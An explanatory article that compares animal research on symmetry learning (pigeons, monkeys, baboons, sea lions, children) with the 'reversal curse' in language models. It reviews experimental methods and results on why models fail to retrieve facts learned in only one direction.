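# What comparative research on symmetry learning reveals about relational generalization failures in language models

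## What is symmetry, and how is it tested?

In the study of learning, symmetry means going from B to A after learning only to go from A to B. A student who learns to pick the right picture for each word in a foreign language can usually also pick the right word for each picture without being taught to. Psychologists have looked for this ability in pigeons, monkeys, sea lions and children since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have encountered a similar question in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that has learned a fact in one order often cannot retrieve it in the other.

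To test a pigeon for symmetry, an experimenter first trains it with a row of three keys, small discs that light up with colours or shapes. The centre key turns red, and then a triangle appears on one side key and horizontal lines on the other. Pecking the triangle brings food. On other trials the centre key turns green, and pecking the lines brings food. *A successful search for symmetry (and other derived relations)* (Urcuioli, 2015) describes this as the usual layout for pigeons. Once the bird chooses accurately, the experimenter puts a shape in the centre and the two colours at the sides. A bird that has inferred the reverse relation consistently pecks red after the triangle and green after the lines, without being taught to.

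To test symmetry in a language model, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, wrote facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences that always put her name before the description, then gave it the description and asked for the name. A model that has inferred the reverse answers "Daphne Barrington", or at least gives her name a higher probability than another invented person's name. GPT-3 did neither, and the paper's title has become the standard name for the failure. The direction that the experimenter trains is the forward direction, and the untrained one is the reverse.

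### Three properties of equivalence

The psychologists' definition grew out of a reading lesson. *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* (Plazas, 2025) describes how the American psychologist Murray Sidman worked in 1971 with a young man with an intellectual disability. The young man learned to choose the right picture on hearing each of 20 words, and to choose the right printed word on hearing the same 20. After learning these 40 relations, he could also match the pictures to the printed words and the printed words to the pictures, which made 40 more relations that nobody had taught him.

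Sidman and Tailby (2006), in *Discriminação condicional vs emparelhamento com o modelo*, the Portuguese translation of their 1982 paper, asked what a learner has acquired after being trained to choose B when A appears. Correct choices in training show only that the learner follows this conditional rule, not that it treats A and B as interchangeable. They therefore turned each property in the mathematical definition of an equivalence relation into a test. The notation aRb means "given a, the subject chooses b".

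- Reflexivity requires aRa. The subject matches each stimulus to itself. Teaching this directly proves nothing, because someone who seems to match red with red may in fact be matching red with "bright". The subject has to do it with new stimuli and without reward for the right answer.
- Symmetry requires that aRb bring bRa with it. Having learned to choose b when shown a, the subject chooses a when shown b, with no further training.
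- Transitivity requires that aRb and bRc together bring aRc. The subject links a to c although the two have never appeared together.

A subject that passes all three tests with a set of arbitrary stimuli shows stimulus equivalence. For the symmetry test, Sidman and Tailby required that the subject already be familiar with each stimulus both as the one shown first and as one of the options. Otherwise a failure might mean only that the subject had never seen b come first.

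The reading study had tested symmetry indirectly, in combination with transitivity. Spoken words cannot be presented side by side as options, so Sidman could not easily show a picture and ask for the matching sound. Training supplied aRb and aRc, where a is the spoken word, b the picture and c the printed word. If the first relation is symmetric, it also gives bRa, and bRa followed by aRc gives bRc by transitivity. Matching pictures to print therefore requires both properties, as does matching print to pictures. In the 1982 experiment, Sidman and Tailby taught eight children to match Greek letters and included some pairs in which both members were printed, so they could test symmetry by itself.

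### A matching-to-sample experiment

Nearly all of this research uses some form of matching-to-sample. The subject sees one stimulus, the sample, and earns a reward for choosing the stimulus the experimenter paired with it, called the correct comparison. The pairing is usually arbitrary, so the subject cannot choose correctly by looking for a resemblance.

In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022), a baboon approached a touch screen and touched the shape shown there. The shape vanished and two others appeared lower down. Touching the correct one delivered a few grains of wheat, while touching the wrong one brought up a green screen for three seconds. Each baboon learned two pairs at a time, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. With only one pair, a baboon could have earned every reward by always touching B1 and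 ignoring the first shape.

Trials came in shuffled blocks of 40, with 20 for each pair. Training continued until the baboon got at least 16 of the 20 trials (80%) right for each pair within one block. Because the criterion applied to each pair separately, a baboon could not pass by favouring one shape. The baboons needed an average of 64 blocks, or more than 2,500 trials, to learn their first two pairs.

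After training, the experimenter in most studies tests for symmetry by mixing probe trials in with rewarded forward trials. The probe trials present B1 or B2 as the sample and offer A1 and A2 as the comparisons. They usually bring no reward because, as Chartier and Fagot explain, a reward would teach the relation that the experimenter wants to see emerge without training. The rewarded forward trials keep the animal responding.

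If a symmetry test offers two comparison stimuli on each trial, a subject that has learned nothing about the reversed relation will be right about half the time. Evidence of symmetry therefore requires a score that guessing is unlikely to produce, and guessing produces high scores more often on short tests. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes a chimpanzee study whose symmetry test had 12 trials. An animal guessing between two choices on every trial would get nine or more right about 7% of the time.

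The required strength of the reverse link is partly a matter of convention. Strict symmetry would mean that the subject knows the pair equally well in both directions. Colombo and Scarf see little or no evidence of that in animals, and they follow the usual practice of accepting a reverse link weaker than the forward one if it is statistically significant.

Chartier and Fagot used another method to look for weak links. They rewarded the baboons on reversed trials and measured how fast the animals learned. Some reversed trials kept the original pairings (B1 with A1), and others switched them (B1 with A2). If forward training had already built some link from B to A, the baboons should learn the original pairings faster.

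Another version of the task, successive matching, shows only one comparison at a time, in the same place as the sample. Responding to the comparison earns food only if the two belong together, so a trained pigeon mostly holds back when they do not. Urcuioli scores this by dividing the response rate on rewarded trials by the sum of the rates on rewarded and unrewarded trials. A pigeon that pecks 30 times on a rewarded trial and 10 times on an unrewarded one scores 0.75. Perfect performance is 1.00 and chance is 0.50. For the symmetry test, the experimenter compares pecking on reversals of the rewarded pairs with pecking on reversals of the unrewarded ones.

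Some results resemble symmetry without meeting the definition. Athabasca University's tutorial *Concept Definition* describes a hypothetical girl who learns to choose the picture of a radio when her teacher says "radio". If she later says "radio" on seeing the picture, she has done something she wasn't taught, but she has not passed a symmetry test, because she was trained to choose, not to speak. A proper test would show her the picture and have her choose among spoken words.

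### The same test for a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the token that really did come next becomes more probable. Models that generate text in this way, one token after another, are called autoregressive. The probability of a whole text is then a product in which each token depends only on those before it:

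P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B from a context that contains A. Answering the reverse question requires predicting A from a context that contains B, which is a different conditional probability that the sentence does not directly train.

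Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Berglund and colleagues used it to teach GPT-3 about Daphne Barrington, a fictitious person, so the model could not have already learned the reverse order from the web. One set of 30 facts put the name first, and another 30 put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, all in the same order. A further set gave other facts in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that facts are reversible.

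Berglund and colleagues tested the model with questions and sentence openings that had not appeared in training. They checked whether its most probable answer was exactly right. Picking one of the 30 names in a set at random would succeed 3.3% of the time. For facts taught with the name first, they also compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training data. This second measure is much closer to the pigeon's task because it compares one right answer with one wrong one, and it can detect a reverse link too weak for the model to produce the name. Testing does not change the model's weights, so every prompt works like an unrewarded probe trial.

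All of this concerns knowledge in weights, which the model learned in training, as opposed to knowledge in context, which it can read in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that a model can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". Jeon and colleagues therefore treat reasoning about a fact in the prompt and retrieving it from weights as separate problems, since a model may do the first well and still be unable to do the second. The animal experiments resemble the in-weights case, because during a probe trial nothing on the screen shows the pigeon which pairs it learned.

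The two tests do not match exactly. In training, the description of Daphne Barrington always followed her name, so the reverse prompt is the first time the description appears without the name before it. Under Sidman and Tailby's condition, this is not a fair test of symmetry. Neither Sidman and Tailby nor Berglund and colleagues draw this comparison, but it follows from the two designs.

### When the reverse does not follow

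A learner should reverse a relation only if it is symmetric, meaning that whenever it holds in one direction, it also holds in the other. Marriage is symmetric, because if Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann. Plazas gives being a sibling and being adjacent as further examples. Parenthood is not symmetric. If Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Ann's child, and a learner who concluded that Ben is Ann's parent would be wrong. The relation that holds in the opposite direction, in this case "is a child of", is called the inverse and written R⁻¹. A symmetric relation is its own inverse.

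Other statements have no usable reverse. "The apple is red" does not determine the answer to "What is red?", because many things are red. In Berglund's sentences, "is" expresses identity, because each description is meant to fit exactly one person. If Daphne Barrington is the director, then the director is Daphne Barrington. In the apple sentence, "is" only ascribes a property. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat "A is B" and "B is A" as shorthand. They say a fair test teaches ARB and asks for A from B under the correct inverse R⁻¹. Swapping the words where no valid inverse exists tests for a different fault, which they call over-reversal.

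A pigeon in training learns something like "if red, then triangle". That does not entail "if triangle, then red", just as "if it rained, the street is wet" does not entail that a wet street means rain. The reverse is a sensible guess because the pairing is one-to-one, but a pigeon that fails to make it has not reasoned incorrectly. "Symmetry" in the behavioural sense describes what a subject does, and it is not always a valid inference.

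Plazas extends the objection to the theory Sidman built on these tests, which holds that a word and the thing it stands for are equivalent, and so symmetrically related. Plazas replies that the name "Fido" refers to a dog, but the dog does not refer to the name. A person can pass the matching test by choosing the dog given the name and the name given the dog, even though reference runs only one way. This seems to be a sound objection to Sidman's theory of meaning, but the test still measures whether people can use a learned pair in both directions.

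For the model, the reverse does follow logically, but Berglund and colleagues don't rely on logic alone, because a language model learns to predict what people write, which may differ from what is true. They also argue that people often state the same fact in both orders, so if one text contains "A is B", then "B is A" is more likely to appear somewhere too. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reverse. A pigeon trained on two pairs in one direction has had no evidence that pairs tend to occur in both orders.

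### What might symmetric inference require?

Language is the oldest candidate explanation for why people usually pass symmetry tests and other animals usually fail them. Urcuioli recounts that Sidman's group found symmetry in most of the children they tested but in none of their monkeys and baboons. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, note that many researchers think symmetry is how children connect words with things, and that some believe only humans develop it spontaneously. Researchers disagree about whether language depends on these abilities or the abilities depend on language. According to the systematic review *Naming*, Sidman thought that equivalence makes symbols possible, whereas the psychologists Horne and Lowe thought that people pass equivalence tests largely because they name the stimuli.

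The main alternative explanation is training history. Before they enter a laboratory, children have spent years going from words to things and back, unlike laboratory pigeons. Researchers have focused mostly on two kinds of added training. Identity training pairs each stimulus with itself, A with A and B with B, so that the subject sees every stimulus in both roles. In multiple-exemplar training, the subject learns both directions of many pairs and is then tested on the untrained direction of new ones. If either produces symmetry in an animal without language, language is not strictly necessary for symmetry.

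A model's architecture, the way it is built, is much easier to vary than a pigeon's, and engineers can also change what the model is trained to do. In masked training, the model fills in hidden words using the words on both sides or a partly hidden copy of the text, so it sometimes has to recover A from a B that comes later. Jeon and colleagues report that models trained this way are much less prone to the reversal curse. They argue that hiding words cannot be the whole explanation, because practice at filling the gap in "___ is B" helps with "B is ___" only if the network stores the link between A and B in a form it can use in either position.

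## What do language models fail to reverse?

Three groups found the reversal curse in 2023, each using a different method. Berglund and colleagues finetuned existing models on invented facts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, traced a model's answers back to the training texts that made them more likely. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on made-up biographies. Their agreement is more convincing because the methods have different weaknesses.

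### Invented people and real celebrities

The largest model Berglund and colleagues finetuned, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, learned the invented facts well enough to answer in the order it had seen. It gave exactly the right name 96.7% of the time when training had put the description first, and the right description 50.0% of the time when training had put the name first. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word. When asked in the reverse order, the model scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

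Comparing probabilities did not reveal a weaker link either. Berglund and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and the correct name was not significantly more probable than a random wrong one in any of the 12 runs. A test on 30 facts could miss a small effect, but in 11 of the runs the wrong name had the slightly higher average.

Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the reversal failure by varying the learning rate and batch size, repeating the experiment with one of Meta's Llama-1 models, adding other facts stated in both orders, and enlarging the training set from 3,600 short documents to 40,000. The larger set raised one of the forward scores to 99.9%, but the reverse scores stayed at zero.

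The reversal failure also occurs without names. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues taught Llama-1 models how to respond to 1,100 questions. They trained some models on instructions that put the question first, such as answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web", and others on instructions that put the answer first, such as answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?". Both instructions ask for the same behaviour. For 1,000 of the questions, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so the models could learn what such instructions meant. On the remaining 100, models trained with the question first got more than 80% right, while the others got less than 7%, a score Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance.

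The best-known example of the reversal curse involves Tom Cruise. In 2023, GPT-4 could name his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. For the 1,573 child-parent pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent and asked for the child. It succeeded on only 33% of these pairs, although it had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer.

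Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative and not a direct test of the curse, because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and the model may have overgeneralized from that training. To check for this, the researchers tested Llama-1 models that had received no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

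Fame itself may also create the imbalance. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counts how often people and things appear in pretraining data, and attributes asymmetries between logically equivalent facts to one member of a pair appearing far more often than the other. Tom Cruise and his mother are presumably such a pair. The celebrity test therefore shows that GPT-4's knowledge was lopsided, but the experiments with invented people are much better evidence of the cause.

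### Evidence from pretraining

Finetuning on a few thousand sentences changes a trained model only slightly. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text, and they might generalize differently there. Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters using influence functions, which estimate how much adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of a given answer.

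Grosse and colleagues looked for the texts that did most to make "George Washington" likely after the prompt "The first President of the United States was". These texts consistently mentioned the office before the man. To test the effect of order, they wrote sentences about a fictional first president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Sentences that put the office before his name had high influence however they were worded, while those that began with his name had much less.

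Deleting the office from a sentence that began with Pfaff's name did not change the sentence's influence. The reversed sentence had evidently made the string "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general, without teaching the model which office he held.

Translation showed the same pattern. The texts that most helped a model translate English into Mandarin were mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. In one example, the influence score fell from 0.116 to 0.030 when Grosse and colleagues swapped the order of the two languages. Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020.

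Grosse and colleagues suggest a reason why language models fail to reverse facts. A model passes text through a stack of layers. The lower layers work out what the words already in the text refer to, and the upper layers predict the next word. When the model reads "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers process Washington's name. To complete "The first President was", the upper layers must produce his name. The layers do not share weights, so changing what one set of layers stores about Washington does not directly change what the other stores.

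Influence functions only approximate the effect of small changes around the model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that a model could still learn to generalize across word orders through processes that the approximation misses. Even so, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026), who co-wrote the Berglund paper, credits their work with co-discovering the curse.

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided both the approximation and the uncertainty about training data by creating the data themselves. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography that gave the person's name first, followed by their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They also trained the models on reverse questions and answers about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain day in Princeton. They then tested the models on the same kinds of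 questions about the other half.

The models scored close to zero, even when the question supplied all six facts and asked only for a first name. Allen-Zhu and Li reworded each biography five times, shuffled its sentences and repeated the full name in each one. They also tried three model designs, models 5.5 times larger and a population 50 times larger. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name, but then, as they note, the question no longer reversed the order of the text.

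Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment largely meets Sidman and Tailby's condition that each stimulus be familiar in both roles, which the GPT-3 experiment did not. They drew all first names from a list of 400 and all birth cities from a list of 200, so the practice questions about the first half of the population had already put the same cities in questions and the same first names in answers. They had other reasons for this design, but it means that unfamiliar positions cannot explain the failure.

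*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) mathematically analyses a simplified model in which one block of a weight matrix holds the forward facts and another would have to hold the reverse ones. Under the paper's assumptions, training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the correct reverse answer gets exactly the same score as every wrong answer. Berglund and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in GPT-3's probabilities.

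### The same facts in the prompt

The models can still reverse a relation when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave the same four sizes of GPT-3 a prompt containing an invented fact in one order and three worked examples of the task, then asked for the fact in the other order. The smallest model scored 96.7% on facts that put the description first, and every other score was 100%.

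| How the fact was worded | Same order, from weights | Reverse, from weights | Reverse, from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

*Accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the experiments of Berglund and colleagues.*

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the finetuned model had to pick one name out of everything it had learned, while the prompted model only had to copy the right part of a sentence in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the conditions more equal in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, and separately put the same documents into the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. Both models then faced the same questions. The researchers scored each answer by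 comparing the probabilities of the correct option and several wrong ones, without showing the model the options.

On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model given the facts in its prompt was right nearly every time. The finetuned model was almost never right, although guessing among the four names would have been right 25% of the time. It always gave the highest probability to names that had come last in its training sentences, whatever the description, so it had learned which names tend to be answers. GPT-3 may have done the same, since its reverse scores were also below chance.

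Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better than finetuning on them, but by less, when they contained 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp, which required finding the inverse relation as well as swapping the two words. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words interfere with reasoning over a long prompt.

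Another set described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Finetuning alone produced more correct reversals than chance would, probably because the documents supported the answer in more than one way. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may judge "eagles are a type of bird" more likely if it has also learned that eagles have wings. This result qualifies the finding of Berglund and colleagues, who used isolated facts about each person. It is weak evidence of symmetry, though, because the model may have reached the answer by association, without reversing the statement.

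Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap between finetuning and prompting. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, including reversals, and then added these inferences to the finetuning data. On the celebrity facts, finetuning then worked nearly as well as putting the documents in the prompt. The original documents already implied these inferences, but the finetuned model used them only once the training text stated them. They tested a single model and no reasoning models, so the size of the gap may differ in other models.

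### Latent learning

A second paper, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), uses an idea from research on rats to explain why the same sentence is so much more useful in a prompt than in the weights. The psychologist Hugh Blodgett introduced the term "latent learning" in 1929 for what rats learn in a maze without any immediate use for it, and Edward Tolman later developed the idea. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes, but if the experimenter later puts it back hungry, it hurries to where the food was. According to Lampinen and colleagues, language models mostly lack this ability. Training stores information in a form that suits the task at hand, and the model may not be able to retrieve it for a different task.

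They illustrate the claim with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and four situations. A model trained on the sentence can name Plato's student, whether or not the sentence is in its prompt. It can also name Aristotle's teacher if the sentence is in the prompt. It can therefore recall the fact, and it can reverse such a fact when given it. But it generally fails when asked who taught Aristotle without the sentence in its prompt, because training never required it to combine those two abilities.

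Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The relations came in pairs, such as "contains" and "subset of". The training data included the reverses of 19,800 facts but left out the other 200. In one training sequence out of eight, a fact and its reverse appeared together. The models learned to recall the forward facts and to reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they got almost none of the 200 missing reverses right.

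The proposed remedy resembles episodic memory, the memory of particular past experiences. During training and testing, the researchers placed the document containing the needed fact in the model's context, along with some irrelevant documents. The models then answered questions about the missing reverses very well, because retrieval had turned the hardest of the four situations into one they could already handle.

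When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training sequences that showed a fact and its reverse together, the models with retrieval scored only about 12%. They had the right document in view but had not properly learned to use the fact in reverse. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could find the right document, because the researchers chose it for them. They call this "oracle" retrieval and acknowledge that a real system, like a person trying to remember something, will sometimes fail to find what it needs.

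Lampinen and colleagues draw a helpful parallel with rats in mazes, but it fits the symmetry experiments less well. Rats show latent learning, and damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory, impairs it in some cases. Monkeys and baboons also have a hippocampus, but they failed the symmetry tests of Sidman's group. If reversal required only memory for past episodes, they should have passed. The 12% result suggests one possible explanation. An animal might remember the training trial but never have learned that it can use a remembered pair in the other direction. Nobody has shown that this happens in monkeys.

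### Recent models

The 2023 scores come from models that are now several generations old. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, a direct question gave the part that came first in the article and asked for the part that came later, and a reverse question did the opposite. If an article says that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

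Calderon and colleagues first tested whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the article up to the missing words and checking whether it could supply them. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. When GPT-5 had to reply at once, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones about the facts it had stored. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but GPT-5's 74% is far above the near-zero results with invented facts.

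The most likely explanation for that 74% is that the training data contained many of the facts in both orders. Calderon and colleagues defined "reverse" by the order in a single Wikipedia article, and another page may well contain the opposite order, such as "The Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig." Berglund and colleagues had predicted that large and varied training sets would hide the curse in this way. Retrieval and explicit reasoning cannot explain the result, because the models had no search engine or other tools and the researchers had switched reasoning off.

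The companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm this for GPT-5, but a controlled experiment shows that training on both orders of a fact would be enough. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on artificial networks of facts and found that forward and reverse accuracy became almost identical when the data showed both orders. The paper also separated the effect of word order from that of the meaning of inverse relations, and attributed the reversal failures to word order.

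Explicit reasoning closes most of the remaining gap. Many recent models can write out intermediate text, usually called thinking, before they answer. With thinking switched on, GPT-5 improved by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored. This would explain why it helps even with questions that have no steps to work through, such as the one about the Boardwalk. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model could not otherwise produce reliably, but no more than 20% of the facts the model had not stored.

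Writing out intermediate steps can turn a backward search into a forward one. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could supply the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. It could, however, find the preceding verse in the Bible by writing down the number of the verse it had been given, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with the new number. This worked because Bible verses, unlike Austen's sentences, are numbered. Bible texts on the web have these numbers both before and after each verse, so the model had learned to go from verse to number and from number to verse.

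Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found a more general version of this. A model that writes before answering can produce facts related to the question, and these make the right answer easier to retrieve. In effect, the model uses its own weights to do some of the retrieval that Lampinen and colleagues did for their model. But the model may invent these facts, and Gekhman and colleagues show that when it does, the final answer is more likely to be false too.

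*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared how four reasoning models answered trivia questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concluded that, by default, the models do not reason as well as they can when they need to recall something, and that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve this.

The remaining difficulty is harder to interpret. When Calderon and colleagues turned their questions into multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in Google's summary of the work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that the reversal curse is a problem of recall and that the models do hold the link in both directions.

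That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk puts the name "Oasis" in the prompt. A model with only a forward link, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, could check each band listed and choose the one that leads to the club. Thinking might work similarly, if the model writes down some likely bands and checks where each first played. Both results are compatible with a model that has learned the fact in only one direction and answers the reverse question by testing candidates.

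The reversal curse should therefore matter most for facts that the training data states in one direction only. These are likely to be obscure facts, which recent models do have trouble recalling. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without thinking, however, it could reliably recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model could answer in both directions, so the reversal curse may account for some of that shortfall.

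Models may also fail to reverse new facts that a company adds by finetuning, since the documents may mention them in only one order. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several ways of training models to reverse facts. It found that when a fact links A to B, a model could get from B to A only if its training had at some point required it to predict A.

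## Do other animals infer the reverse of what they were taught?

Most animals that psychologists have tested do not infer the reverse of a pair they learned in one direction. The best-known failure comes from Sidman, Rauzin and colleagues (1982), who gave much the same task to three rhesus monkeys, two baboons and six children of about five in *A Search for Symmetry in the Conditional Discriminations of Rhesus Monkeys*.

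### Monkeys, baboons and children

The monkeys learned to press a green patch after seeing a vertical line and a red patch after seeing a horizontal one. In the symmetry test, they saw a colour and chose between the two lines. Sidman and colleagues also trained the monkeys to match each line and each colour to itself, and mixed these identity trials with the others, to make every stimulus familiar both as the first stimulus shown and as a choice.

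Two of the monkeys received no food on the probe trials. To keep them from noticing, the experimenters had already cut rewards on ordinary trials to one in every five correct choices. Both monkeys still got more than 90% of the trained line-to-colour trials right during the test. On the reversed trials they scored 55% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

The third monkey did receive food for correct reversed choices, and it scored 56% on one test and 49% on the next. The food also made it worse at trials it had already mastered. Sidman and colleagues took this as further evidence against symmetry, because if the monkey had already inferred the reversed relations, rewarding them should not have disrupted its performance.

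The children pressed larger keys and earned chimes and a penny for each right answer. Nobody explained the rule to them. Four of the six reversed the pairs almost without error. A fifth scored 17%, partly because she pressed both lines at once on a third of the probe trials. She scored 50% on a second test. The sixth scored 56% and did not improve in two more tests.

These two children's results made Sidman and colleagues suspect the procedure. When a vertical line is on the centre key and both lines are on the side keys, a subject can choose by comparing the side keys with the centre one. On a reversed trial the centre key shows a colour, so the subject has to tell the two lines apart without a third line for comparison. The identity trials may not have taught the children to do this. Both children passed after the researchers changed the training, but they had taken several tests by then,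 and the repetition may have helped.

Sidman and colleagues replaced the identity trials with trials that linked the lines and colours to two new shapes, an X and a plus sign, but this did not help the monkeys. One monkey failed to learn part of this in 130 sessions and succeeded only after training with a single comparison at a time. On the symmetry test, it then almost always chose the vertical line after red, which was wrong. It had also learned to match red to the plus sign and the plus sign to the horizontal line, so it could have found the right answer by either symmetry or transitivity, but it used neither.

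The two baboons, trained with the original procedure, scored between 44% and 49% on four tests. One then got food for every correct reversed choice in 20 more sessions, and its scores were still fluctuating after 12 of those sessions.

Sidman and colleagues said that no number of failures could prove monkeys incapable of symmetry. They thought the basic problem might be that the experimenter had misjudged what controlled the animals' choices. Where the experimenter sees a trial as linking "vertical" with "green", the monkey may have learned to link "vertical line in the centre" with "green patch at the side". On a reversed trial the line is at the side and the green patch is in the centre, so the monkey sees neither of the things it learned about.

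Later work partly supports this suspicion. Chartier and Fagot cite studies of pigeons, rats and primates in which a stimulus's position was part of what the animal had learned. But position cannot be the whole explanation. Colombo and Scarf describe an experiment in which pigeons were trained with the stimuli in several positions, so that position no longer identified a stimulus, and the pigeons still failed.

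Sidman and colleagues suggested two other remedies. One was to teach animals many pairs in both directions. The other was to use stimuli that matter to the species, such as monkey smells and sounds in place of lines and colours.

### Counting the successes

Psychologists have since run dozens of such tests. *An update on the search for symmetry in nonhumans* (Lionello-DeNolf, 2021) reviewed 16 studies of 94 animals, including pigeons, rats, capuchin monkeys and baboons. About 30% of the animals showed symmetry. The best evidence came from successive matching, which shows one comparison at a time, when training included both identity and arbitrary pairs. In 24 earlier studies, 95 of 229 animals (41%) had shown at least some evidence of symmetry.

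Symmetry looks less common among animals when counted by study than these percentages suggest. Chartier and Fagot tallied the verdicts in Lionello-DeNolf's two reviews, which cover 40 studies. Sixteen studies produced no evidence of symmetry, and only seven produced clear evidence with no obvious alternative explanation. Of those seven, five used pigeons, two used sea lions and none used primates.

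The counts differ partly because their standards differ. An animal can count toward the 41% if it scores somewhat above chance, whereas a study is among the seven only if it withstands every objection. Large studies also carry more weight in a count of animals. Pigeons made up 182 of the 229, so the overall percentage mostly describes pigeons. Some studies report only a group average, so a reviewer has to count either all of their animals as successes or none.

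Percentages for each species are even less reliable. Both sea lions in the earlier studies passed and both baboons failed, but two animals are weak evidence about a species. The species were also trained differently. Rio, one of the sea lions, had practised many pairs in both directions, unlike Sidman's baboons.

Researchers differ on how many of the six capuchin monkeys in one study inferred the reverse of what they were taught. The monkeys learned pairs of shapes and then took a short test with the pairs reversed. Colombo and Scarf credit two monkeys with significant backward associations. Chartier and Fagot compared the scores with chance and found that only one monkey passed, in one session, and that a preference for one of the shapes could explain its score.

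In all seven clear successes, the animals were trained from A to B but also learned to match stimuli to themselves, to choose the odd one out, or to go from B to A with some of the pairs. Navarro and Wasserman call such additions "associative scaffolding", which animals sometimes need before they express symmetry. The successes therefore show that pigeons and sea lions can reverse a pair after suitable preparation, but not that an animal does so after learning the pair in only one direction, which is the situation of a language model that has read a fact in one order.

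### Traces of a reverse link in baboons

Chartier and Fagot tested whether training baboons in one direction creates any link in the reverse direction. They trained the baboons on two pairs of shapes, then rewarded them on reversed trials that either kept the original pairings or switched them. All 20 Guinea baboons completed both versions, with new shapes each time. Twelve began with the original pairings and eight with the switched ones. The computer assigned the shapes to their roles at random, so differences between shapes could not make one version easier across the whole group.

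| | Original pairings, reversed | Switched pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of 40-trial blocks needed to learn | 42.0 | 77.1 |
| Correct choices in the first block | 54.1% | 45.6% |
| Correct choices in the first block, better-learned pair only | 66% | 32.5% |

*Results of the reversed trials in the experiment of Chartier and Fagot.*

The baboons learned the original pairings faster than the switched ones, which suggests some reverse link. They needed about a third fewer blocks than in their first training to learn the original pairings, and about three quarters more to learn the switched ones.

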